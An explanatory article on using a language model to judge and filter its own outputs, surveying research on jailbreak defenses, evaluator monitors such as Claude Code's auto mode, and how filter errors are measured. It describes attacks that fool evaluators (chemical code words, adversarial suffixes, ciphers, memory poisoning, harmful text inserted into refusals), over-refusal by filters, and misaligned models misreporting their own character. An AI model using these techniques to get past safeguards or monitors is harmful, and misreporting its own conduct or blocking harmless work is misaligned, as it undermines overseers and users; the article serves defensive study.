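# Using a language model's self-assessment to filter its own outputs

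## How a self-assessment filter works and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a large amount of existing text. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests and answer truthfully, but the training sometimes fails. A cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can still get a model to give instructions for a weapon, and an ordinary question can still get a false answer. One remedy is to check each answer before the user sees it. The system gives the finished answer to a language model with a question such as "is this harmful?" and withholds the answer if the verdict is bad. When the same model writes and judges the answer, the system is called a self-assessment filter.

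A self-assessment filter is attractive because it doesn't require training a second model, compiling a list of forbidden words, or having a person read the outputs. But whatever led the model to make a mistake in an answer may also lead it to misjudge that answer.

### One request, step by step

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest designs. A user sends a prompt, and the generator, the model or model call that writes the answer, produces a text. The system pastes that text into a fixed template, which contains a question about whether the text includes harmful content and allows two replies, "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". The evaluator, the model or model call that judges the text, reads the template and picks one. The system then applies a rule to the reply.

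Each step involves a choice, such as what the evaluator reads. In the design above it sees only the answer, which attackers can exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who, against an earlier Anthropic defence, told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Without the question, such an answer seems to be about cooking. After the team switched to an evaluator that reads the answer together with the conversation, hired attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. The rate fell by about half, though both counts are small.

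Giving an evaluator more context can also make it less accurate. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a model that runs commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", an evaluator checks risky commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the evaluator sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but nothing else the agent wrote, so that the agent's text can't persuade it to approve a command. When Anthropic left that text in, the evaluator did worse on a test set of overeager actions.

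The verdict can be a word or a number. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to say whether an answer contains flaws, then looked past the word to the probabilities behind it:

score = Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.75. The system blocks any output that scores above a set threshold.

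The last part of the filter is the rule, which can release the answer, block it, send it back for a rewrite or escalate it. Saunders and colleagues also trained their model to write a new answer when given a question, an answer and a critique. In Claude Code, a blocked command goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and escalates to the human. Escalation to a second evaluator is also common. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) pairs an evaluator that uses little compute with one that uses more, and sets two thresholds on the first evaluator's score. The first evaluator decides the clear cases at either end, and the second handles only those with scores in between.

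### What generator and evaluator share

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A generator and its evaluator can run on the same weights even though the evaluator has no record of writing the output. Phute and colleagues' filter, for example, can be a new instance of the generator's own model. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes a similar pairing at OpenAI, where the model that writes code and the model that reviews it are both part of Codex, the company's coding model.

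A model can write an answer and then be asked to rate it in the next message of the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to rate the same work more favorably this way than when it is presented in a new conversation.

The evaluator can also be a different model from the generator. One version of the Constitutional Classifiers++ system guarded Claude Opus 4 with evaluators built from other, smaller models. The final version adds a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activity while it writes. The probe is not the generator judging itself, but it does use what the generator has computed. Product descriptions often leave unclear whether the two are the same model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Auto-review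 as passing risky actions to "a separate agent", which may well run on the same weights as the generator.

Strictly speaking, an evaluator is doing self-assessment only if it has the same weights as the generator. Much of the best evidence comes from evaluators that judge work from other sources, and it may not apply to self-assessment. Khullar and colleagues distinguish on-policy judging, where a model assesses what it has just produced, from off-policy judging, where it assesses fixed examples or the work of others. Developers usually test evaluators off-policy, because a fixed set of examples is easy to reuse, and then deploy them on-policy.

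### Harm, correctness and character

People use "self-assessment" for three different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

A verdict on harm is a judgment about whether a piece of text is dangerous or abusive. This is the verdict that matters when an attacker has tricked the generator and only the evaluator can still block the output. Two questions depend on it: whether a model can reject what it has just agreed to write, and what happens when developers train one model both to attack and to defend.

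A model can judge whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer trivia questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks. They then showed each model the question with its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "True", which they call P(True), distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well. For their largest model, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. A correctness check would still pass an accurate recipe for a nerve agent, which a harm check should reject, and it would reject a wrong date for a battle, which is harmless. Confidence scores and critics (models that developers prompt or train to find faults) mostly concern correctness.

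Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) is a question about the world, even when the answer is the model's own, because it concerns whether that answer is correct. They contrast it with a question about the model, whether it will be able to answer, which they trained models to predict before any answer existed.

A model's reports on its own character or conduct are also self-assessments, but much less reliable ones. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of one model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, on narrow sets of bad examples such as insecure code or reckless financial advice. All six began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a badly behaved one, and asked which it resembled. Three copies picked the badly behaved AI almost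 every time. The other three, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, picked the well-behaved one every time. Yet when the researchers drew ten answers to each test question, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

A model's self-assessment can also err in the other direction, by reporting a fault the model doesn't have. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 test of lie detectors, checks for these false confessions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

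A filter uses the model's judgement of one text at a time, so it does not need the model's report on its own character. But the copies that called themselves well-behaved raise the possibility that training can change how a model acts without changing how it judges itself, or the reverse.

### From training data to live filter

The idea predates the chatbots that now use it. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) found that language models could, to a considerable degree, detect toxicity in the text they produced, and called this ability self-diagnosis. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI and Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic followed with their own work in the summer of 2022.

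In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues put self-critique to a different use in *Constitutional AI*, which was to produce training data. They gave a model trained only to be helpful a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. After the model complied, they asked it to say what was harmful in its answer, judged by a principle from a short written list (the "constitution"), and then to rewrite the answer to remove the harm. They repeated this several times with randomly drawn principles and trained the original model on the final rewrites. In a later stage, a model chose the better of two answers, and they used its choices as the signal for further training.

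Training uses these critiques to adjust the model's weights. The finished assistant then answers without an evaluator, so users don't wait for critiques. A live filter leaves the weights unchanged and judges each answer as the model produces it. A wrong verdict from a live filter affects one exchange, whereas systematic errors in the verdicts used for training change the model itself and affect answers that no evaluator ever saw.

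Live filters are now common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an evaluator would check commands in place of the user in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic had earlier run a test with 1,053 paid testers, inserting one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the evaluator stopped 89%. This is evidence about AI judges in general, because the evaluator may be a different model from the one that proposed the command.

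### Counting the errors

A filter can fail in two ways. A miss (false negative) is a bad output that it lets through, and a false alarm (false positive) is an acceptable output that it blocks. Suppose a generator writes 100 outputs, 10 bad and 90 acceptable, and an evaluator scores each for harm from 0 to 10. The numbers below are invented.

| Rule | Bad, blocked | Bad, released (misses) | Fine, blocked (false alarms) | Fine, released |
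|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Block scores above 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 88 |
| Block scores above 5 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| Block everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

With the threshold at 5, the filter misses 2 of the 10 bad outputs, a miss rate of 20%, and blocks 9 of the 90 fine ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Because the two rates have different denominators, a filter with a modest false-alarm rate can still block more fine outputs than bad ones. Here, 9 of the 17 blocked outputs were fine.

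The filter in the bottom row has no misses, but it is worthless. Bai and colleagues similarly note that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be perfectly harmless and "completely useless". Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a miss rate reported without a false-alarm rate.

All four rows use the same evaluator and scores, and only the threshold changes. To measure the evaluator separately from the threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one bad and one good output. If the bad output has the higher harm score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

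Deployed systems face the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Claude Code's evaluator has a quick first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The 0.4% is based on 10,000 real actions and the 17% on only 52, so the 17% is much less precise. Cunningham and colleagues instead started with a limit on refusals, 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set the threshold to meet it.

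Two more measures describe the whole system, including the generator. One is over-refusal, which means declining or blocking acceptable requests. It includes more than the filter's false alarms, because the generator may decline a request before the filter has anything to judge. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) measures it with XSTest and FalseReject, two test sets built to catch needless refusals, and uses another language model to sort the replies into refusals, full answers and safe partial answers. Developers increasingly report over-refusal alongside the opposite error. In its 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported progress over an earlier model in both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

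The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain harmful output that get past all the defenses combined. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts. The generator refuses 70 and gives harmful answers to the other 30, and the filter misses 20% of those answers. Six attempts succeed, so the attack success rate is 6%, although the filter's miss rate is 20%.

A filter can easily get credit for errors the generator never made. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with the safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one attempt in 720, so the evaluator had almost nothing left to catch. On a different set of attacks, which the safety company Apollo Research planted directly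 in records of coding sessions, the same product's evaluator missed 7%, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

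## Asking a model whether its own answer is harmful

To test what an evaluator can catch, researchers need harmful answers. In 2023, Phute and colleagues collected theirs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, both prominent then but long outdated now. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to give detailed harmful answers when the request was framed as fiction. The team took 50 harmful and 50 benign answers from each model, then had both models judge all of them with the yes-or-no question described above.

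In half of those judgments, the model was evaluating its own answer, though the prompt called each answer only "the following text" and didn't identify the writer.

### Question first or text first

The question can come before the text or after it. Phute and colleagues tried both:

| Evaluator | Writer of the answers | Harmful answers caught (question first / last) | False alarms (question first / last) |
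|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

Moving the question from before the answer to after it made almost no difference to how many harmful answers the models caught. When Llama 2 judged its own answers, it caught 98% of the harmful ones instead of 96%, a difference of one answer out of 50. But its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 9%. With the question first, it had blocked answers to harmless requests, such as how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think that being told to look for harm before reading the answer makes a model too quick to judge it harmful. They didn't test this explanation, and GPT-3.5 made no false alarms in either order, so the effect may not carry over to other models. A developer can easily check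 by running the same labeled answers through both templates.

Llama 2 also raised far fewer false alarms on its own answers than on GPT-3.5's. It may have judged its own writing more leniently, but the two sets of answers differed, so GPT-3.5's may have looked more harmful.

The order of the evaluator's verdict and explanation also matters a little. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges, mostly of text that other models had written. The judges did slightly worse on average when the prompt asked for the verdict first, and the gap was larger for small models.

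### What fifty answers can show

GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms on its own 50 benign answers. That sounds like a false-alarm rate of zero, but a filter with a real problem could easily get through 50 answers without showing it. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 50 independent answers is

(1 − p)^50

For a true rate of 1%, this is about 61%, so a clean run would be the likeliest result. Even for a true rate of 6%, it is nearly 5%. Researchers often rule out only those rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, the highest rate still possible is

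p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the team would have needed about 300 benign answers with no false alarms. The difference matters in deployment, where most answers are usually harmless.

If a model fails to flag one of 50 harmful answers it gave, its measured miss rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 9%.

Phute and colleagues tested their filter on harmful answers that were easier to recognize than a random sample would have been. Llama 2 often sounded compliant without writing anything dangerous, so the team picked out the explicitly harmful answers by hand. This was a sensible way to ensure that the "harmful" examples were harmful, but it left out borderline answers, such as vague instructions or a dangerous step in the middle of an innocent text, which an evaluator is most likely to misjudge. The paper's claim that the filter cut attack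 success to "virtually 0" therefore applies only to blatant cases.

### Showing the evaluator the request, the answer or both

The evaluator in that experiment saw only the answer. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, compared three arrangements:

- **Request only.** The evaluator reads the user's message before the generator runs. This is the cheapest arrangement, because the system never generates an answer to a blocked request. Strictly speaking, though, the model is not assessing its own output.
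- **Answer only.** The generator writes first and the evaluator reads the result. The attacker's text never reaches the evaluator directly.
- **Both.** The evaluator reads the request together with the answer. It has the most context, and the system has the most text to process.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and added to each a suffix of odd-looking text that an automated search had found to make the generator comply. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no words of refusal and the filter let it through. This measure is crude because a useless or garbled answer also counts as a success.

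Without a filter, 95% of the attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, succeeded. The table shows the results when Vicuna also served as the evaluator. The last column covers 100 harmless requests with no suffix. For these, Brown and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, and the percentages are calculated from those scores.

| What the evaluator read | Attacks that succeeded | Plain harmless requests blocked |
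|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95% | – |
| Request only | 0% | 2% |
| Answer only | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 3% | 8% |

The suffix made Vicuna write harmful answers but did not make it approve them. Llama 2 showed the same pattern. Having it judge its own answers cut attack success from 45% to 1% when it read only the answer, and to 2% when it also read the prompt. Llama 3 and GPT-4 did about as well when they judged other models' answers, so the benefit did not depend on self-assessment.

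Vicuna's perfect score when reading only the request does not show that it was detecting harm. When Brown and colleagues attached a suffix to 100 harmless requests, such as how to brew coffee, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 blocked all of them, and GPT-4 blocked 68. Vicuna therefore blocked every request with a suffix, harmful or not, as would a rule that rejected anything ending in gibberish. It could tell harmful requests from harmless ones when neither had a suffix.

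Brown and colleagues argue that it is unclear how a model should handle a harmless request that contains an attack string, and few honest users would send one. Vicuna's errors are harder to excuse when the harmless requests end only in a run of exclamation marks, the text from which the attack search starts. Vicuna blocked 91% of these requests, while Llama 2 blocked 11% and Llama 3 and GPT-4 blocked none.

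All of these false alarms come from evaluators that read only the request. An evaluator that reads only the answer doesn't see the odd text, but it can be fooled by the code words for chemicals described in the previous section. Each arrangement therefore protects against an attack that can fool the other. Vicuna had more misses and more false alarms when it read both than when it read the answer alone, even though reading both ought to combine the advantages.

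### When the request helps

*Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for a stronger model. The researchers asked three models to translate French sentences into English. The models were supposed to refuse the offensive ones. The researchers kept 445 offensive sentences that all three models had failed to refuse and 482 inoffensive ones that all three had translated, then asked each model to reconsider its own work.

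OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini caught 75.8% of its 445 offensive translations and let through roughly 108. It blocked about 11 of the 482 inoffensive ones, a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

When GPT-4o-mini judged only the French sentence, it caught the same share of offensive material, but its false-alarm rate rose to about 17%. Including the translation helped it correctly classify most of the suspicious sentences as inoffensive. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the request alone, so a developer can't assume that more context will help a particular model.

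The wording of the question mattered even more. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% across seven versions of the prompt. Releasing every translation would have been right 52% of the time, so the worst prompt was not much better than no filter. The two error rates above are for the best prompt, which Liu and colleagues identified on the same sentences, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results on new material.

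Results also varied by model. Gemini caught only about 36% of its offensive translations, though it blocked almost none of the others. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the three, was right 56.9% of the time, barely better than releasing everything. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge the other two models' translations. It caught 79.5% of the offensive ones, a slightly higher share than among its own, but its false alarm rate rose to 18%. In this test, judging its own translations did not make GPT-4o-mini less accurate overall.

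A miss rate of 24% is far above the 2% that Phute and colleagues measured, but the two tests use different definitions of harm. A model might approve an accurate translation of an insult because translating it is arguably a legitimate service, while there is less room to disagree about whether instructions for making explosives are harmful.

### Comparison with dedicated moderation tools

Developers can also filter answers with tools built for the purpose. Brown and colleagues tested three commercial moderation services on Vicuna's answers to the attacks. With these filters, 86% of the attacks still succeeded against OpenAI's service, 60% against Perspective, and 56% against Microsoft's Azure service. When Vicuna judged the same answers, none of the attacks succeeded.

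They also tested Llama Guard 2, a version of Llama 3 that Meta trained to recognize unsafe text, but their results for it conflict, so the comparison is best disregarded. They report that 83% of attacks still succeeded when Llama Guard 2 read both the request and the answer. Elsewhere they give it an F1 score of about 84 for the same task, which it could have reached only by catching at least 70% of the harmful material.

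Even for the three services, the gap may be due more to how harm is defined than to the quality of the classifier. Perspective, for instance, grew out of efforts to find toxic comments, and polite instructions for breaking into a database are not toxic in that sense. A general language model can apply whatever definition of harm is in the prompt.

Biskupski and Kleber's results support this reading. They tested four specialized safety models on custom criteria, including damage to a company's reputation. On average, all four did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar or smaller size. But one of them, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen on four of the six tasks its training covered. A specialized safety model can therefore be the better choice when its categories match the harm a developer wants to stop.

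### A harder test in 2026

When Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the yes-or-no question with fifteen other defenses under common conditions, it looked much weaker than in the early results, where it had seemed a nearly complete defense. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They ran nine published attacks on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and used GPT-5-mini, with manual checks, to judge which answers gave real help. They measured over-refusal on the 250 harmless questions in XSTest.

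| Defense | Average attack success (AdvBench, nine attacks) | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| Self-evaluation | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| JBShield | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% |

About 153 of the 450 attempts succeeded without a defense, and 80 succeeded with self-evaluation. The filter therefore stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. By comparison, Phute and colleagues' evaluators caught 98% of the harmful answers they had written themselves. Twelve of the other fifteen defenses had a lower average attack success rate than self-evaluation.

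Several of those twelve did so by refusing nearly everything. Prompt Guard stopped every attack but also refused every harmless question. Self-evaluation had the lowest over-refusal of all sixteen defenses, with 13 refusals compared with 20 for the undefended model. A filter that only blocks answers cannot make the generator refuse less often, so this drop is probably chance variation between runs, and self-evaluation added few refusals, if any. But SafeProbing, which checks the model's internal signals while it writes, was a better compromise, with almost the same over-refusal and less than a third of the attack success.

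The result was weaker partly because the attacks had changed. Brown and colleagues used suffixes from a search method called GCG. When Mia and colleagues ran GCG against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, it never succeeded, so the filter had nothing to stop. Newer models resist some older attacks without a filter, so the filter has to deal with the attacks that still work. Its success against these varied widely. Self-evaluation cut the success rate of one attack, which hides requests in a cipher, from 40% to zero, but it cut the success rate of another, called TAP, only from 40% to 38%.

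The standard for a harmful answer also differed. Phute and colleagues kept only blatant examples, while Mia and colleagues counted any answer that gave meaningful help with the harmful request, which can include less obvious ones. The evaluator and the prompt were different as well, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much both matter. The early tests were therefore probably easier than the conditions a deployed filter faces, and the fall from 98% to about half doesn't mean that models became worse at judging themselves. Mia and colleagues tested only small models, so these figures don't establish how well the leading models of 2026 would do. Brown and colleagues also found that attackers who adapt to the evaluator reduce its protection.

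### Time, and harm before the final answer

Self-evaluation also takes extra time, though how much depends on the task. On XSTest, the average response took 14.4 seconds with self-evaluation and 13.6 without it. The reported number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) did not rise, even though the method has to read every answer again, so the XSTest figures may leave out part of the evaluator's work.

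Mia and colleagues ran a separate test on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents. They compared four defenses against three attacks, and self-evaluation was the slowest against each. Under one attack, the average time rose from 122 seconds to 503, and under another from 33 to 104.

In return, no attack produced a harmful final answer. Without the filter, the three attacks had succeeded on 25%, 17% and 12% of the tasks. These percentages imply 52 tasks. Each attack's true success rate with the filter could therefore still be as high as about 6%, by the calculation used above for the 50 benign answers.

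However, the final answers gave a misleading picture of what the agent had done. Under one attack, 94% of its plans were unsafe even with self-evaluation switched on. Under another, which puts harmful material in the agent's memory, 96% of the memory entries were unsafe. An agent also needs checks on its actions, because a filter on the final answer acts too late to undo a plan that the agent has already carried out or a memory that it will use again.

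### When the verdict never comes

All of these error rates depend on the evaluator replying with one of the permitted verdicts, which it often doesn't do. Phute and colleagues told Llama 2 to choose between two exact replies, but it sometimes wrote something else, and they had to sort its replies by hand. Some replies may have been left out of the count, since a false-alarm rate of 9% is impossible with 50 answers (four false alarms would be 8% and five would be 10%).

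Newer models still sometimes fail to answer in the requested format. Biskupski and Kleber asked their 37 judge models for a verdict in a simple structured format that a program could read. In a first test on 15 inoffensive examples, seven models produced it less than 90% of the time. Some judges that passed later gave verdicts that weren't among the options. When asked whether two statements were "similar" or "not_similar", GPT-4o-mini and others sometimes replied "somewhat_similar", which a program expecting one of two labels can't use.

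The failures were worst on jailbreak attempts, which are some of the most important cases for a filter to catch. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning about them, models with up to 32 billion parameters often gave only 74% to 85% of their replies in the right format. A filter built this way would have no usable verdict on up to about a quarter of these attempts.

An evaluator can also refuse to judge. Developers train models to avoid harmful material, and a model may treat a request to assess such material as a request to help with it. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini occasionally refused Biskupski and Kleber's tasks for this reason. The researchers also had to drop three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked the test material.

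Such refusals are easy to overlook. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to score a Portuguese-language model's answers to six safety questions. On two of the six, Claude refused to give any score, whatever the answer was. The service returned each refusal as a normal response rather than an error, so the scoring program averaged the scores for the other four questions. When Menezes and colleagues checked their project's earlier results, they found the same gap in all eight sets of scores. This study and Biskupski and Kleber's concern judging in general, but a model that judges its own answers could fail in the same way.

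A live filter must either release an answer or hold it back, even when the evaluator gives no verdict. A program that blocks an answer only when it finds the words "Yes, this is harmful" will release every answer that the evaluator refused to judge. It is safer to release an answer only after a clear "No".

Suppose an evaluator reads 100 harmful answers. It flags 90, approves 2 and gives no usable verdict on 8. A developer who leaves out the missing verdicts will report a miss rate of 2 in 92, or about 2%. If the system releases the 8 answers that have no verdict, the true miss rate is 10%. If it blocks them, the miss rate is 2%, but the system will also block harmless answers that have no verdict. If the evaluator flags 3 of 100 harmless answers and gives no usable verdict on another 5, the false-alarm rate is then 8%.

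If the evaluator doesn't give a clear "Yes" or "No", the system can try again before blocking the output. Asking the same question again is unlikely to help much, since Biskupski and Kleber's better judges gave the same verdict at least 95% of the time over five runs. Phute and colleagues suggest restricting the evaluator's output to "Yes" or "No". This ensures a usable format, but a model that would have refused may choose between the two words more or less arbitrarily, so developers need to test these forced verdicts separately. The system can also pass the case to a different evaluator or to a person.

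In Menezes and colleagues' work, Claude's refusals to judge depended on the question rather than the answer, so a refusal is not good evidence that the answer is harmful. A filter that blocked every answer the judge refused to assess would block a careful, useful reply to a sensitive question along with a dangerous one. The researchers recommend recording the judge's refusals for each item. For a live filter, this means counting missing verdicts separately for each topic, because the overall rate can be low even if the judge never gives a verdict on one topic.

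## Why a model can reject what it has just written

In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Vicuna complied with 95% of the attacks and then, as evaluator, rejected all the resulting answers. The weights were the same both times, but the task changed from continuing a text to classifying one.

### Continuing a text and classifying it

A language model writes one token at a time and chooses each token in light of everything before it, including its own words. Once an answer has begun "Sure, here is how", instructions are a far likelier continuation than a refusal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency autoregressive consistency. By their definition, a model has it on a set of texts if, for every text and every small number ε, there is a position after which the model always satisfies

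P(next token | text so far) > 1 − ε

In other words, the model eventually becomes almost certain of what comes next.

Real models' predictions are less certain than that. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama models without safety training gave to each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off. The researchers consider values around 0.5 high, because text can usually continue in several good ways.

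The same tendency may explain why safety training often changes little beyond the start of an answer. Training corrects a model most where its prediction is worst. For a single token, the correction to the model's score for the right token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a refusal and gives a later word 0.99, the correction for "Sorry" is 95 times as large. The model thus learns to start a refusal and completes it using what it had already learned. Later words with probabilities nearer 0.5 still receive sizable corrections, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the paper's proof.

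An attack that gets the model past the opening words therefore meets little resistance. Even when two safety-trained models had already begun to refuse, inserting a short harmful passage partway through the refusal made the rest of the answer harmful in more than 75% of tests. Lyu and colleagues then trained one of these models, Llama 2, to return to refusing after such a passage, and the rate fell below 6%.

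An evaluator doesn't start with this commitment. The harmful answer reaches it as part of a question, and its own reply is still empty.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) roughly compare the two situations in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. They noticed that models sometimes add a warning after writing something harmful. Their method, SafeProbing, appends "Note that this is" to an unfinished answer and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If that continuation is likely enough, SafeProbing stops the answer.

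Without a defense, Qwen2.5-7B answered safely in 27% of cases under the AutoDAN-Turbo attack. Probing at a random fifth of the tokens raised this to 96%, but a single probe at the end of the answer raised it only to 29%. Giving Qwen the finished answer with a separate question about harm, as Phute and colleagues' filter does, raised it to 88%. Across two models and three attacks, the separate question did better than the final probe in five of six comparisons. The methods differ in wording and threshold, and the probe uses a lightly retrained copy of the model. Still, the results suggest that a new question can elicit a judgment that the model no longer expresses when it continues its answer.

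### How large the gap is

*Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models recognize harm without avoiding it. The study used 500 prompts from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites harmful requests from AdvBench and hides them in innocent-looking tasks, such as filling in a table. Each model answered the prompts and, separately, judged whether the prompts were harmful. A GPT model judged the answers.

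| Model | Called the prompt harmful | Answered safely | Called it harmful but answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 63% |

The larger Qwen model recognized every prompt as harmful and still gave harmful answers to 79% of them. The models judged the requests, not their own answers, so the recognition rates don't measure how often an output filter would catch a harmful answer. All 500 prompts were harmful, so the test couldn't measure false alarms either.

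In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to seven models, including GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and found a gap in almost all of them. On another 480 prompts, built from AdvBench with four attacks, Qwen2.5-7B recognized the harm but answered harmfully 62% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 21% of the time. In another 15% of cases, Llama failed to recognize the harm but still answered safely.

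Autoregressive consistency explains why a model continues a harmful answer, but not why it starts one when it would call the prompt harmful. The first of these studies offers a clue. The researchers deleted the words of a prompt one at a time to see which most influenced the output. When Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma answered a prompt, the 15 most influential tokens included 16% of the original harmful request. When they classified the prompt, the top 15 included 33%. For Llama, the share rose from 21% to 30%. In one example, the influential words during answering included "create" and "summarize", which came from the text disguising the request. During classification, they included "stealing" and "hacking". Asking a model about harm thus seems to make the request influence its output more and the disguise less.

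*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports a related gap in ten open models, which could often identify what a harmful request in an unusual script meant without acting on that meaning.

### Asking for the verdict before the answer

The simplest way to use this recognition is to have the model judge the request before answering it. SAGE, a method that Ding, Kuang and colleagues propose, wraps every user message in a fixed instruction with two checks. The model must look for harmful meaning, including attempts to get around its rules, and then break the task into parts to see whether an innocent-looking task conceals a harmful one. If it finds anything harmful, it must reply "I cannot assist with this request because" and give the reason. Otherwise it must help. The model doesn't write out its checks, so the whole process takes a single call.

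If the checks work, the answer opens with a refusal, and autoregressive consistency should help to sustain it.

SAGE cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 57% to 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 67% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 5% on Gemma-2-9B. With Phute and colleagues' filter, 7%, 29% and 25% of attacks still succeeded on the same three models. Ding and colleagues, like Brown and colleagues, counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, but GPT-4o's ratings of harmfulness also fell. Llama's average rating dropped from 3.20 to 1.06 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

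Both the checks and the instruction about how to reply matter. Under two strong attacks on Gemma, removing the checks raised attack success from 0% to 84%, and removing the reply instruction raised it to 87%. The 87% figure is misleading, however, because under one of the attacks, 86% of the answers contained no refusal phrase but their average harmfulness was only 1.16, so most were probably harmless.

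A model that reasons before it answers doesn't necessarily do this checking well on its own. DeepSeek-R1 had an average attack success rate of 84% over four attacks without SAGE and 0% with it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes one way such reasoning fails. The model correctly detects a risk, then assumes the user has a good motive, such as education or self-defense, and gives an answer that someone could still abuse.

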